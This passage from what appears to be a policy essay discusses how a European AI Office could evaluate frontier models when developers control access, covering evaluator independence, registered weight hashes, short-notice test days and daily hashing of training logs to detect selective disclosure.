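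The regulator objects that a developer who controls the connection can choose which model, settings and records the regulator sees. An honest developer can also leave out an important file because its own search failed to find it, as Anthropic's missed transcripts show. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that even an evaluator with good access has to rely on judgment, because companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute.

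An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to press that company. METR receives access and free computing from several developers it reviews, and gives technical assistance to the AI Office. Its criticism of Anthropic suggests that this support has not silenced it. The Office should still not let a developer choose the evaluator.

Concern about theft justifies keeping the weights in the zone and watching the connection closely, but not letting the developer choose the questions, the date or the version of the model. The AI Office could accept the security conditions and refuse to give the developer those choices, for instance by requiring the weights to match a registered hash, picking the test day at short notice and bringing its own questions on a sealed machine.

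A developer can be selective with its training logs more easily than with the model. If the developer sent the Office a hash of its logs every day, the Office could detect later edits. But it could detect a test that the developer never logged only if an employee mentioned it or the cloud company's bills showed computing that was missing from the logs.
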